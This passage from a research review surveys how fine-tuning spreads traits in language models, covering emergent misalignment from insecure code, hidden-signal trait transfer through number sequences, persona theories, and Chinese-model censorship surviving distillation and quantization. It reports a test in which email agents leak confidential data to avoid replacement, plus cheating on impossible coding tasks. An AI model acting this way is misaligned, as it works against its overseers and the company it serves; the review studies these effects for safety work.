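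| Starting model or training data | Extremity on right-wing prompts | Extremity on left-wing prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

All three copies became more extreme on both sets. On the right-wing prompts, the copy with balanced training was as extreme as the one with right-leaning training. The researchers present their effect as different in kind from the loss of safety training, and they seem to be right for plain questions about the environment or medicine. But some loss of safety training probably also contributed to the most alarming quotations, which mostly came from leading questions.

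The two problems also need different remedies. Mixing in the original safety examples restored refusals in the chemistry experiment from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, but general safety examples did little to fix Bakman and colleagues' privacy models. A developer who finds a problem after fine-tuning needs to know which of the two it is before adding data.

### Spillover that improves a model

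OpenAI has deliberately tried to produce broad beneficial effects. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues wrote realistic conversations that test fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. During reinforcement learning, they replaced 5% of a model's usual training data with these conversations and rewarded answers that showed the traits. A comparison model got the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

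The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the model got significantly worse on three. Many of these evaluations measure honesty or caution, which the training had rewarded in twelve different domains, so they only partly test topics the training didn't cover.

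A second experiment comes closer to answering the question, because the 5% consisted entirely of conversations about health and the evaluations had nothing to do with health. The model improved on 17 of the 19 evaluations. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. On the questions that Betley and colleagues used, it gained 3.7 points, which could have been chance. When the researchers instead left health and science out of the training conversations, the model still improved on health evaluations.

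Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether the conversations themselves were responsible by keeping them but rewarding general helpfulness and following instructions instead. The resulting model didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven. The subject matter was the same for both, so the difference came from what the training rewarded.

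Some of the gain comes from the trait-trained model being more cautious. It refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, up from 13.2%, and 2.7% in everyday chat, up from 1.5%. But it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only questions both models answered. On the 16 evaluations that used data from real ChatGPT-style traffic, the average gain was 3.6 points, which is probably closer to what users would notice.

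### Opinions learned as letters

Fine-tuning can change a model's answers across topics but only within one format. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama assistant on multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. "Alignment" here means that the probabilities the model gives to options A, B, C and D match the percentages of people who chose them, which is unrelated to safety.

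Jo trained copies of the model on one survey topic each, such as religion, gender or COVID-19, and tested them on the others. With one exception, training on any topic brought the answers on every other topic closer to the public's. Some of the largest shifts toward the public's answers were on trust in institutions, after training on COVID-19 or politics. Jo also took a model trained on all the topics together and sampled 100 free-form answers to each of eight questions, two of which asked for its views on the death penalty and universal healthcare. The answers were not discernibly different from the starting model's.

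When trained on one topic, the model may mostly have learned how survey answers are usually spread over the options, though multiple-choice tests alone would make it look as if its opinions on all the other topics had changed. Rescaling the starting model's probabilities by a single factor, with no training, reduced the average distance from the public's answers from 0.22 to 0.17. Fine-tuning reduced it to 0.13 on new questions. Rescaling can't change which option has the highest probability, so about half of the improvement required no change of opinion.

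The free-form check consisted of reading a few hundred answers from a very small model, so it could have missed a modest shift. Jo's other experiment shows that free-form answers can change when the training answers are text. After training on the very short answers from the game show *Family Feud*, the same model wrote shorter replies in general. When asked for a joke, it gave the set-up but not the punchline.

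### Which features of the data predict a wide effect?

**A consistent slant or trait** in the training is the best-supported predictor of changed answers on other topics. Betley and colleagues paired the same insecure code with different requests, Graham and colleagues paired the same questions with answers of a different slant, and Jagadeesh and colleagues applied different rewards to the same conversations. In each study, the effect on topics outside the training data changed with the attitude being taught. The direction of the effect is often predictable too, but less so when the slant is a matter of style. For example, when Graham and colleagues trained one copy of a model on the opinions of a snobbish lover of classical music, it moved right politically on some subjects and left on others.

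There is good evidence that answers change more when the test looks like the training data. When Betley and colleagues repeated their unrelated questions but required answers formatted as Python code, misaligned answers became more common in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on number sequences generated by a model instructed to be evil, and the misalignment was strongest when the questions had the same structure as the training data. But format can't be the only factor, because training on Graham and colleagues' academic essays affected ordinary chat more than training on the same content in a chatbot's tone. Perhaps the academic voice suggested a more definite kind of person.

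Damage from fine-tuning tends to spread to questions that the starting model represents similarly to those in the fine-tuning data. This similarity predicts which questions will be affected better than it predicts how broadly the damage will spread. The evidence comes from small open models and is fairly strong because it includes an intervention as well as correlations. The practical drawback is that a developer needs access to the model's activations and a list of topics to compare.

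A larger share of slanted examples in the fine-tuning data generally produces a larger effect, but there is no common threshold. Betley and colleagues cite work in which broad misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure code. Fine-tuning on left-leaning economics kept half its effect when 50% of the examples were slanted.

The number of examples and their apparent harmlessness are poor predictors of whether fine-tuning will change answers on other topics. Fifty answers about workplace policy were enough to shift GPT-4.1's answers on unrelated subjects, and both Graham and colleagues' and Bakman and colleagues' data would pass an ordinary safety filter. Sometimes even a careful reader would find nothing harmful in the data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model wrote number sequences, and the researchers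 deleted any that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still cause misalignment.

The size of the effect depends on the model as well as the fine-tuning data, so the data alone doesn't predict it well. Fine-tuning on the same 6,000 pieces of insecure code produced misaligned answers half the time in GPT-4.1 and almost never in weaker models. The same 200 left-leaning answers shifted GPT-4.1 about twice as far as Gemma.

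## Can the same fine-tuning data generalise differently from different starting models?

Fine-tuning on insecure code and on political essays affected some models much more than others. Starting models can also differ in what they learn from the same data. A limited set of examples usually fits several rules, and those rules may give different answers on every topic the examples leave out.

### Why examples leave the rule open

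When training Gemini 3 Flash, Google DeepMind wanted the model to ask for clarification if a request was vague, so the team generated conversations in which it did. The trained model asked for clarification all the time, even in reply to "What is 1+1?". Each conversation was reasonable, but together they were equally consistent with "ask when the request is vague" and "always ask".

Probability theory gives a simple picture of how the starting model could settle such a case. Suppose two rules, A and B, might explain the training data. Then

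odds of A over B after training = odds before training × (probability of the data under A ÷ probability of the data under B)

If both rules predict the data equally well, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Fine-tuning doesn't literally do this calculation, but the comparison is useful.

The invented delays in the broadband company's chats fit both "deceive people whenever it's convenient" (rule A) and "follow the company's script on cancellations" (rule B). Suppose earlier training favours A by 4 to 1 in one assistant and B by 4 to 1 in another. After the same fine-tuning, the first will probably suggest lying to the father about his car, and the second probably won't.

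If the data also include ten chats in which an agent admits an embarrassing mistake, each twice as likely under B as under A, they multiply the odds in favour of B by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The first assistant's odds then go from 4:1 for A to 256:1 for B. A few clear examples can outweigh the starting model's initial odds, which matter most when the data are ambiguous.

### The cheese experiment

For a demonstration in *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) wrote two model specs, which are developers' descriptions of how their models should behave. The two specs gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. In one, the model prefers things that are affordable and easy to get, and in the other it prefers things associated with American culture.

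Two copies of the pretrained-only Llama 3.1 8B were each trained on synthetic documents discussing a different one of the specs. Both were then fine-tuned on the same chats expressing the cheese preferences. When asked about art, transport and fashion, the copy trained on the affordability documents consistently preferred the cheaper items. The copy trained on the America documents took more pro-American positions on political, economic and cultural questions. The results held across four training runs. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese chats showed these values less strongly, so the chats evidently strengthened them.

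However, documents that praise American culture could make a model more pro-American whatever it learns about cheese. To separate the two effects, Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six open models and calculated

interaction = effect of the cheese chats with the documents − effect of the cheese chats without them

If the documents determine what a model learns from the chats, the interaction should be positive. Across two values and six models, six of the twelve interactions were clearly positive, one was borderline and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama, the family used in the original experiment, had a strong interaction for America (0.16) and none for affordability. Mistral Nemo had the opposite pattern. Even when the interaction was positive, the chats didn't always strengthen the value. In OLMo, the cheese chats made the model less pro-American, and the America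 documents only made the drop smaller.

Baines and colleagues call the effects small and inconsistent. They didn't have all the original data or scoring code, and they trained each version only once, so some of the inconsistency may come from these limitations. Still, the experiment is better evidence that documents can change a model's values than that documents reliably change what it learns from later examples.

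A more artificial experiment produced an effect in the same direction as the original. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) trained models on invented tasks that each had an aligned and a misaligned version, and varied the share of misaligned versions in pretraining. All the models then learned the aligned versions. Retraining them on the misaligned version of one hard task changed behaviour on other tasks more in models pretrained on more misaligned data. The ratio of the change on other tasks to the change on the retrained task rose from about 0.20 to 0.37.

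### A test on misaligned actions

Li and colleagues also tried their method on a safety problem. In the test, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it, and can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data. This time, the starting models had already been trained as assistants. The documents discussed a spec that explains, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgement. The fine-tuning data were single-turn chats that followed the spec and included the assistant's written reasoning.

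| Training | Misaligned actions, Qwen2.5 32B | Misaligned actions, Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting assistant) | 68% | 54% |
| Chats with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then chats with written reasoning | 5% | 7% |

The middle row shows the comparison method, which is based on the first stage of a technique called deliberative alignment. The documents made a large difference to Qwen2.5 and a modest one to Qwen3. When Baines and colleagues tested the released models themselves, Qwen2.5 scored 3% instead of 5% and Qwen3 scored 11% instead of 7%, so Qwen3 was only three points better than with the chats alone.

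More fine-tuning can also close the gap. Li and colleagues kept the documents fixed and increased the number of chats from 1,250 to 80,000. With enough chats that included written reasoning, Qwen3 took almost no misaligned actions with or without the documents. The test could then no longer distinguish the two versions, though a harder one might. Large developers do a lot of reasoning training, and OpenAI's midtraining experiment, described earlier, suggests that this may weaken the benefit of such documents.

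Contradictory examples weaken the effect too. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the chats with ones that went against the spec, misaligned actions rose from 6% to 31% in the Qwen2.5 model trained on the documents, and from 44% to 65% in the one that wasn't. With 20% replaced, the model trained on the documents returned to the starting assistant's rate of misaligned actions. The documents still lowered the rate at every level of contamination.

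The content of the documents also matters. Li and colleagues compared a spec of five bare rules with one that added the reasons for each rule and another that added detailed subrules. Both additions reduced misaligned actions. Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify harmful actions 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with the subrules, and 2% with the reasons.

In a stricter test, Baines and colleagues checked whether documents can teach a model a rule that its fine-tuning examples never illustrate. In their world of trading ships, seven clauses of a charter can decide which crew gets a job, and they fine-tuned models on examples of five of them. The largest model followed the other two clauses 53% of the time if it had read about the whole charter and 19% if it hadn't. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gain shrank when the researchers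 replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions. So the starting model affected behaviour on rules that the fine-tuning examples didn't cover, but not reliably.

Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash in a similar way, using documents about a Gemini with certain good traits and single-turn chats in which it showed them. The team chose four tests unlike the chats. In one, the model acted as a therapist to a simulated client with delusions, and in another, an auditor had five turns to provoke a lapse. Training on the chats improved results on all four tests, and training on the documents improved most of them, often adding to the gain from the chats. Early versions trained on the documents could list the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

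The team also got no benefit from the documents for many weeks. It suspects that starting from a pretrained-only checkpoint was one of the things that eventually helped, because training a finished assistant on documents damaged basic skills such as using tools. The same documents may therefore work differently at different stages of training, although the team didn't test this separately.

### Two models, two datasets

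Researchers deliberately prepared the starting models in these experiments, but Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) compared two existing pretrained-only models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. In a design called cross-tuning, they fine-tuned each model separately on two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, with three random seeds per combination, and measured 32 cognitive biases.

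A cognitive bias here is a change in a model's decisions caused by something that should be irrelevant. The anchoring test, for example, measures how a model's answer about what share of a budget to allocate changes when it is first asked whether the share should be more than 74%. This change gives a score from −1 to 1, and 32 such scores make up a model's bias profile. The study then tested whether profiles were more alike among models that shared a starting model or among those that shared a dataset.

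Their main measure was the silhouette score. For each fine-tuned model,

s = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

where a is its average distance from the other models in its group and b is its average distance from those in the other group. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score of 0 means that a model is no closer to its own group than to the other. If a is 9 and b is 10, the score is 0.1.

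| Grouping | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| By starting model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| By dataset | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

The starting model clearly mattered more than the dataset, whose score was not significantly better than chance. But both groupings are weak. Two models fine-tuned from the same starting model were only about 11% closer together than two from different ones. Much of the remaining variation is probably due to chance, since some biases changed a lot from one seed to another. When Itzhak and colleagues used scores for thousands of individual scenarios instead of 32 averages, both groupings scored better than chance, with 0.066 for the starting model and 0.034 for the dataset. They also found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other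 developers had fine-tuned.

Itzhak and colleagues compare the pretrained-only models with the finished versions on three biases, and the pretrained-only models showed very little of any of them. One is a tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. On this bias, OLMo went from 0.04 before any fine-tuning to −0.32 after its original fine-tuning, while T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. When the researchers swapped the fine-tuning datasets, most of the OLMo models still had negative scores and most of the T5 models still had positive ones. So the starting model influenced which way fine-tuning pushed the bias, even though measuring the bias beforehand would have shown almost no difference between the two. The researchers suggest that pretraining leaves a latent bias, which fine-tuning brings out.

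The result for cognitive biases may not hold for moral and safety tendencies. Developers train assistants directly on refusals and honesty, and refusals are unusually easy for fine-tuning to change, as the third section explained. Tulu-2 and Flan, by contrast, are general instruction sets that weren't designed to change cognitive biases. Bias scores can also reflect ability, because a model that can't follow an argument may answer based on whether the conclusion sounds true. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture, so ability may explain some of the difference between them. The result is good evidence that starting models can matter more than general instruction data, but it doesn't show that a dataset aimed at honesty or harm would have as little influence.

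Models with the same architecture and pretraining data can generalise differently from the same fine-tuning data. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small models on statements about the positions of cities, varying only the initial weights and the order of the data. They then fine-tuned every model to calculate angles between lines joining cities. In each fine-tuning example, the cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test examples combined cities from both groups. Test accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, although the models had been almost equally good at predicting their pretraining data.

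Copying a good model's internal representation of the cities into a poor one raised accuracy to about 28%, while copying its outputs didn't help. This was a geometry task in tiny networks, so it isn't evidence about values, but it shows that models that behave similarly before fine-tuning can generalise differently afterwards. Two assistants with the same score for base alignment could likewise generalise differently after fine-tuning on the broadband company's chats.

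### When different models generalise alike

Other experiments found that different starting models generalise in much the same way. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five assistants from four model families on unsafe advice or on flattery. They varied the amount of data, the learning rate and other settings, then compared the rate of the bad behaviour on the trained topic with the rate on other topics. The rates followed

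Φ⁻¹(rate on the other topic) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained topic)

Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The slope, β, measures how strongly changes on one topic carry over to another. For most pairs of topics, all five assistants fell close to a single line. When the researchers fitted the line to four assistants and used it to predict the fifth, it typically explained 94% of the variation for flattery and 67% for unsafe advice.

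One exception was OLMo 3 7B, which had a slope of 0.16 for medical questions after training on unsafe advice about extreme sports, while the other models had slopes of 0.39 to 0.66. For example, if 2.3% of an assistant's medical answers were unsafe and further training raised its unsafe sports answers from 50% to 84%, its unsafe medical answers would rise to 6.7% with a slope of 0.5, but only to 3.3% with OLMo's slope.

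These results are compatible with the cheese experiment. Openly dangerous advice leaves less room for interpretation than a preference for cream cheese, so the starting model has less influence on how the fine-tuning generalises. The starting model can still affect how readily fine-tuning produces the bad behaviour. The common line doesn't measure this, because it only relates the rate of bad behaviour on one topic to the rate on another.

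Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, covered a wider range of behaviour. For each of 24 traits, such as cooperation or power-seeking, they trained models on 50 examples and measured how the other traits changed. They used Qwen3.5 9B, its pretrained-only version and the much larger Nemotron 3 Super. The changes in one model had a correlation of 0.71 with those in the other two, so most strong effects appeared in more than one model. About half of the variation remains unexplained, though some of that must be noise because they trained each model only once per trait.

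They also found a change that depended more on the starting model than on the trait being taught. Whatever they taught Qwen3.5 9B, it tended to refuse fewer harmful requests, show less care for the user and claim more often to be sentient. Across the 24 traits, the average change had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the assistant and its pretrained-only version. Some of that reflects scores moving towards the middle of the scale, but the correlation was still 0.72 after they allowed for this.

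Hunter and colleagues then fine-tuned the same assistant on data meant to teach no particular trait. The changes were much smaller, but they were also in the direction of the pretrained-only model, with a correlation of 0.43. This gives some support to Ji and colleagues' idea of elasticity, which their experiments had not tested with neutral data. But Tice and colleagues found no such drift in their assistants, so the drift may depend on the model or the data.

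### Does fine-tuning select a character?

The persona selection model, proposed by Marks and colleagues, is one explanation for both the similarities and the differences. On this account, assistant training selects and refines one of the characters learned in pretraining, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, we can ask what sort of character would give that answer to that request, because training makes the Assistant more like that character, even on topics the example doesn't mention.

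This fits Betley and colleagues' explanation of why training on insecure code has such broad effects. It also explains why a model trained to use archaic bird names went on to say that the United States has 38 states, since a character who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century.

How a starting model generalises should depend on which traits its pretraining taught it to associate. For example, GPT-4.1 moved to the right after training on country music, but this shift should be weaker in a model that never learned to associate country music with right-wing politics. Documents can also change what a model expects of a character. Marks and colleagues cite a model trained on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to be Pangolin, the model responded in German, although its training included no demonstrations of this. The cheese documents may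 have worked the same way.

Marks and colleagues describe an internal feature in GPT-4o that becomes more active after fine-tuning has made the model broadly misaligned. Strengthening the feature increases the misalignment, and weakening it has the opposite effect. The same feature is active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining documents, which suggests that fine-tuning drew on something the model had already learned.

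Hunter and colleagues' results are partial evidence against this account. If the Assistant resembles a human character, traits that go together in people should also change together in models. They had Claude Opus 5.5 use known correlations between human traits to forecast how training on one trait would affect others, and its forecasts correlated only 0.32 with the results. Some effects were the opposite of what those correlations would suggest. For example, training on cooperation made models less agreeable and more willing to help with harmful requests.

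The training method also mattered. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same trait produced spillover patterns with a correlation of only 0.42. Hunter and colleagues say the persona selection model doesn't explain this difference. A defender of that model could reply that training on fifty written answers suggests a slightly different character than rewarding the trait does. This is hard to rule out, because Hunter and colleagues admit that their examples carried cues about other traits. They judge the persona selection model "directionally correct" but "far from exhaustive". *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) argues that how far a behaviour spreads also depends on the persona that the training context evokes, relative to the default one.

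Marks and colleagues discuss several cases that are awkward for their account. Assistants sometimes contradict themselves about simple sums, and certain nonsense strings can make them comply with harmful requests. Neither looks like something a human character would do. Marks and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the model playing its character badly. This is plausible, but it makes the account hard to refute, because almost any failed prediction could be explained the same way.

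Another result suggests that assistant training can also affect what a model writes for speakers other than the Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose between a task that Claude likes and a harmful one. The Assistant's preferences shouldn't affect the user's coin, but when heads meant the task Claude likes, the model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The pretrained-only version usually split close to evenly between the two.

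In a strict version of the account, fine-tuning is the odds calculation described above, applied to characters instead of rules. Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat too strong for the evidence, and are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour personas can explain. The account is more useful for suggesting which topics outside the fine-tuning data to test than for predicting the results.

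### Predicting the result from the starting model

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the pretrained-only model's harmful answers predict which questions will get harmful answers after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. The correlation was only about 0.3, which accounts for roughly 9% of the variation between questions. The average scores usually differed as well, so the fine-tuned models hadn't simply returned to their pretrained behaviour.

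Their predictions from internal activations, mentioned in the second section, did better. The typical error was 3 to 7.5 points lower than from guessing the average score for every question. Activations from the pretrained-only model and from the assistant were about equally useful. However, the method has to learn from the scores of a model that has already had the fine-tuning, so the broadband company could use it to decide which further questions to put to its bot, but not to choose which of two assistants to start from.

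Hunter and colleagues compared several ways of forecasting spillover from supervised fine-tuning. The models' predictions of their own changes had a correlation of 0.24 with the results, and Claude Opus 5.5's predictions had a correlation of about 0.35. Telling a model in its system prompt to show the trait, then measuring its other traits, gave 0.58. Fine-tuning other models on the same data worked best, with a correlation of 0.71. So if the broadband company moves its chats to a new assistant, the old bot's failures are a good list of what to test first. The new bot could still show much less spillover than the others, as OLMo 3 did on medical questions, or have a problem that the old one never had.

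## What do models built on Chinese open-weight models show?

Companies that fine-tune open-weight models from China, which anyone can download and adapt, have been running a natural version of these experiments. Many of these models refuse questions about Chinese politics or answer with the government's position. Models from other countries rarely do this, so the tendency is easy to recognise. Most companies fine-tune on unrelated material, such as Japanese web pages or customer support. If the adapted model still gives the Chinese government's position on Taiwan, that answer probably comes from the base model.

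The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint November report that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, though much of that use is hard to track. Smalley (2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and the company behind the coding tool Cursor use the models for tasks including customer assistance, coding and inventory.

### Where the censorship comes from

Chinese regulations require this behaviour. Since August 2023, AI services offered to the public in China have had to uphold "socialist core values" (Ito and Takaguchi, *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, 2025). Under standards published in 2024, a service must refuse at least 95% of sampled questions that it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of sampled questions that it is supposed to answer.

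A developer can partly comply by filtering its own website or app, but this doesn't affect people who download the model. It can also train the model to refuse. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that this restriction then goes wherever the weights go, including into fine-tuned versions. They gave models political requests that were identical except for the country. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the country was China than when it was foreign or fictional, which general caution wouldn't explain.

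### Four Japanese models

Ito and Takaguchi asked 25 models 300 questions in Chinese, including four models that Japanese companies had adapted from Alibaba's Qwen. The questions came from a test set written by a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University, and concerned overthrowing the government, harming national security or China's image, and splitting the country. The researchers limited each reply to 100 tokens and searched it for set phrases, counting "I cannot answer" as a refusal and "As an AI language model" as a reservation.

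| Models | Number tested | Average rate of refusal or reservation | Individual rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 17 | 40.7% | 0% to 67.0% |
| Qwen only | 9 | 54.2% | 29.7% to 67.0% |
| Adapted in Japan | 4 | 11.7% | 0%, 0%, 11.0%, 35.7% |
| Western (all Llama) | 4 | 5.8% | 0% to 21.3% |

The adapted models refused or hedged on an average of 11.7% of the questions, but two never did and another did so on more than a third. Ito and Takaguchi read individual replies and confirmed that the two models at 0% had lost much of Qwen's political slant. According to public information, all four models had further training on Japanese text, so such training alone can't explain why the tendency disappeared from some and persisted in others. The companies disclose little about their training data, and one of them may have included examples on Chinese politics.

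Ito and Takaguchi don't name the adapted models or match each one to its starting model, so we can't work out how much of the starting model's rate each one kept. The model at 35.7% kept about four-fifths of the original rate if it came from Qwen 2.5 32B, which scored 44.7%, but just over half if it came from Qwen 14B, which scored 64.7%.

Their labels also don't distinguish pretrained-only models from assistants, and a company that started from a pretrained-only Qwen may have had little censorship to remove. In Haselhorst and colleagues' activation-matching test, the pretrained-only Qwen2.5 and its assistant version differed most on sensitive Chinese topics, so assistant training had probably added much of the censorship. That may not be true of newer versions, because in *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, Conmy (2026) found that the pretrained-only Qwen3.5 9B was already censored.

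Counting set phrases can miss replies that state China's official position without a refusal or disclaimer. One adapted model replied that the Uyghur independence movement is "illegal, violent and destructive", and the reply as quoted contains neither. The count could miss many such replies. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected about 10,000 English prompts that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 censors, and 97% of the censored replies were stock statements in China's favour instead of refusals.

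Ordinary caution can also be counted as censorship, because some of the questions ask for help spreading disinformation. Llama 2 13B refused or hedged on 21.3% of them, nearly twice the adapted model's 11%. However, the adapted model's answer to one question was that Taiwan is "an inseparable part of China", which is better evidence of Chinese influence than its score.

Waight (2026) found that language models give more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less media freedom. A Japanese customer asking in Japanese might therefore see less of the official position than appeared in this test.

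### Fine-tuning a censored model on other subjects

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) avoided the matching problem by fine-tuning two Qwen3 assistants themselves. They chose 90 test questions, on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and Falun Gong, that the models often answered falsely but sometimes got right. The fine-tuning examples encouraged honesty in general and were unrelated to those subjects.

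In ten attempts at each question, the 8-billion-parameter model revealed 26% of the relevant facts before any fine-tuning and 73% after fine-tuning for honesty. The fine-tuning data didn't contain these facts, so the model must have learned them earlier. Fine-tuning weakened the starting model's censorship on a topic the data didn't cover, but none of the methods tested removed false answers completely.

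Training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, also made the answers more truthful. Alpaca may have eroded the effects of the censorship training, or the habit of giving ordinary helpful answers may have spilled over, and Casademunt and colleagues leave both possibilities open. When they kept the same chat questions but used answers written by a DeepSeek model, truthfulness fell, which suggests that a model can pass on its own traits through the training data it writes. This comparison of datasets used only ten development questions, so it is weaker evidence than the honesty result.

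### Does distillation pass on R1's censorship?

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. DeepSeek made six smaller reasoning models by fine-tuning versions of Qwen and Llama on about 800,000 samples from R1. R1 was the teacher, and the Qwen and Llama versions were the base models. Naseh and colleagues gave the students the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored, and the students censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of them.

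But a few censored examples can be enough to transfer the behaviour. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 7B assistant on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It also censored more questions on other Chinese topics and more often skipped its written reasoning on science questions. Its scores on maths and science benchmarks were largely unaffected, so checking only those would not have revealed the censorship. DeepSeek's own student models did not pick up the censorship, most likely because their training data contained hardly any censored answers.

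Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, found more censorship in one of the six students, a 70-billion-parameter model based on Llama. They prompted it to list topics it avoids, then tested each topic with several requests. It refused groups of topics that the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B answered, including human rights and protests in China. Different prompts may explain part of the disagreement with Naseh and colleagues, who took most of theirs from Reddit and Twitter, but a rate of 0.15% is hard to reconcile with so many refused topics. Casademunt and colleagues noticed in early tests that the same student gave false answers much less often than R1. The student probably picked up some of R1's censorship, but far from all of it.

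### Refusals that came back in a compressed model

Perplexity, an AI search company, tried to remove R1's censorship by retraining it on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics. The resulting model, R1 1776, gave no censored answers to Naseh and colleagues' prompts. Rager and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter version, which Perplexity had made from DeepSeek's Llama-based distillation of R1. At full precision, it answered on all the sensitive Chinese topics they compared. When they compressed it to 8 bits, it refused to answer on ten groups of those topics. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the compressed model skipped its reasoning and apologised that it couldn't answer.

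This compression, called quantization, stores each weight less precisely to save memory, and developers expect it to leave a model's behaviour nearly unchanged. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the full-precision model but served customers the compressed one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

Unlike most of the fine-tuning in this section, Perplexity's covered the censored topics directly. Rounding the weights is unlikely to have created DeepSeek's style of refusal, so the retraining had apparently left the old behaviour in the weights and only just suppressed it. A test of the full-precision model could therefore suggest that fine-tuning had removed a tendency that a small change to the weights would bring back. This is only one model, though, and Rager and colleagues don't show how often this happens.

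### CTGT's finance models

In July 2026, the San Francisco company CTGT announced that distilling a DeepSeek model into an American one had not transferred the DeepSeek model's censorship. CTGT sells distilled models, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that firms in regulated industries hesitate to use models based on Chinese ones, partly because they fear inherited censorship. CTGT's current products don't use Chinese models, but the company would have more to offer if that fear faded. Its chief executive, Cyril Gorlla, told Albergotti that the company had been in touch with US officials about the findings. CTGT has published its prompts, scoring rules and code, so others can check the work.

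Gorlla's *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it* describes an experiment in which CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher and trained students, including OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, only on finance tasks. CTGT tested the models on 152 pairs of prompts, each matching a Chinese subject with a similar one from elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 100. On the core political pairs, the teacher's scores for Chinese and other subjects differed by 45 points more than expected. Every student stayed within one point of its starting model.

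The students, fine-tuned on finance data, clearly inherited their answers about Tiananmen from GPT-OSS. Readers objected that nobody should expect finance data to change those answers, but a test of where answers on uncovered topics come from needs unrelated data. Albergotti's headline suggests that fine-tuning can undo censorship, which the experiment doesn't show, because GPT-OSS didn't have DeepSeek's censorship to begin with. If anything, the result suggests that DeepSeek's own weights would stay censored after a bank fine-tuned them on finance data. Gorlla says that CTGT plans to try a Chinese teacher with a Chinese starting model next.

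Conmy got the opposite result with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had been pretrained but not trained as an assistant. The model denied about 1% of documented facts on sensitive Chinese subjects before training on Qwen3.5 9B's answers to 20,000 general prompts, and about 35% afterward. A filter had found only four China-related examples to remove. Conmy notes that, according to follow-up work, more general political content may be a cause. The difference from CTGT's result might be due to the model's lack of earlier assistant training or to the data, which were far broader than CTGT's. Adding 660 China-related prompts with honest answers from another model lowered the denial rate to around 5%.

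### Is censorship a good stand-in for alignment?

A starting model's censorship can evidently persist after another company adapts the model, but four unnamed Japanese models and a handful of experiments are too little evidence to estimate how often this happens. Honesty and care to avoid harm may not persist at the same rate.

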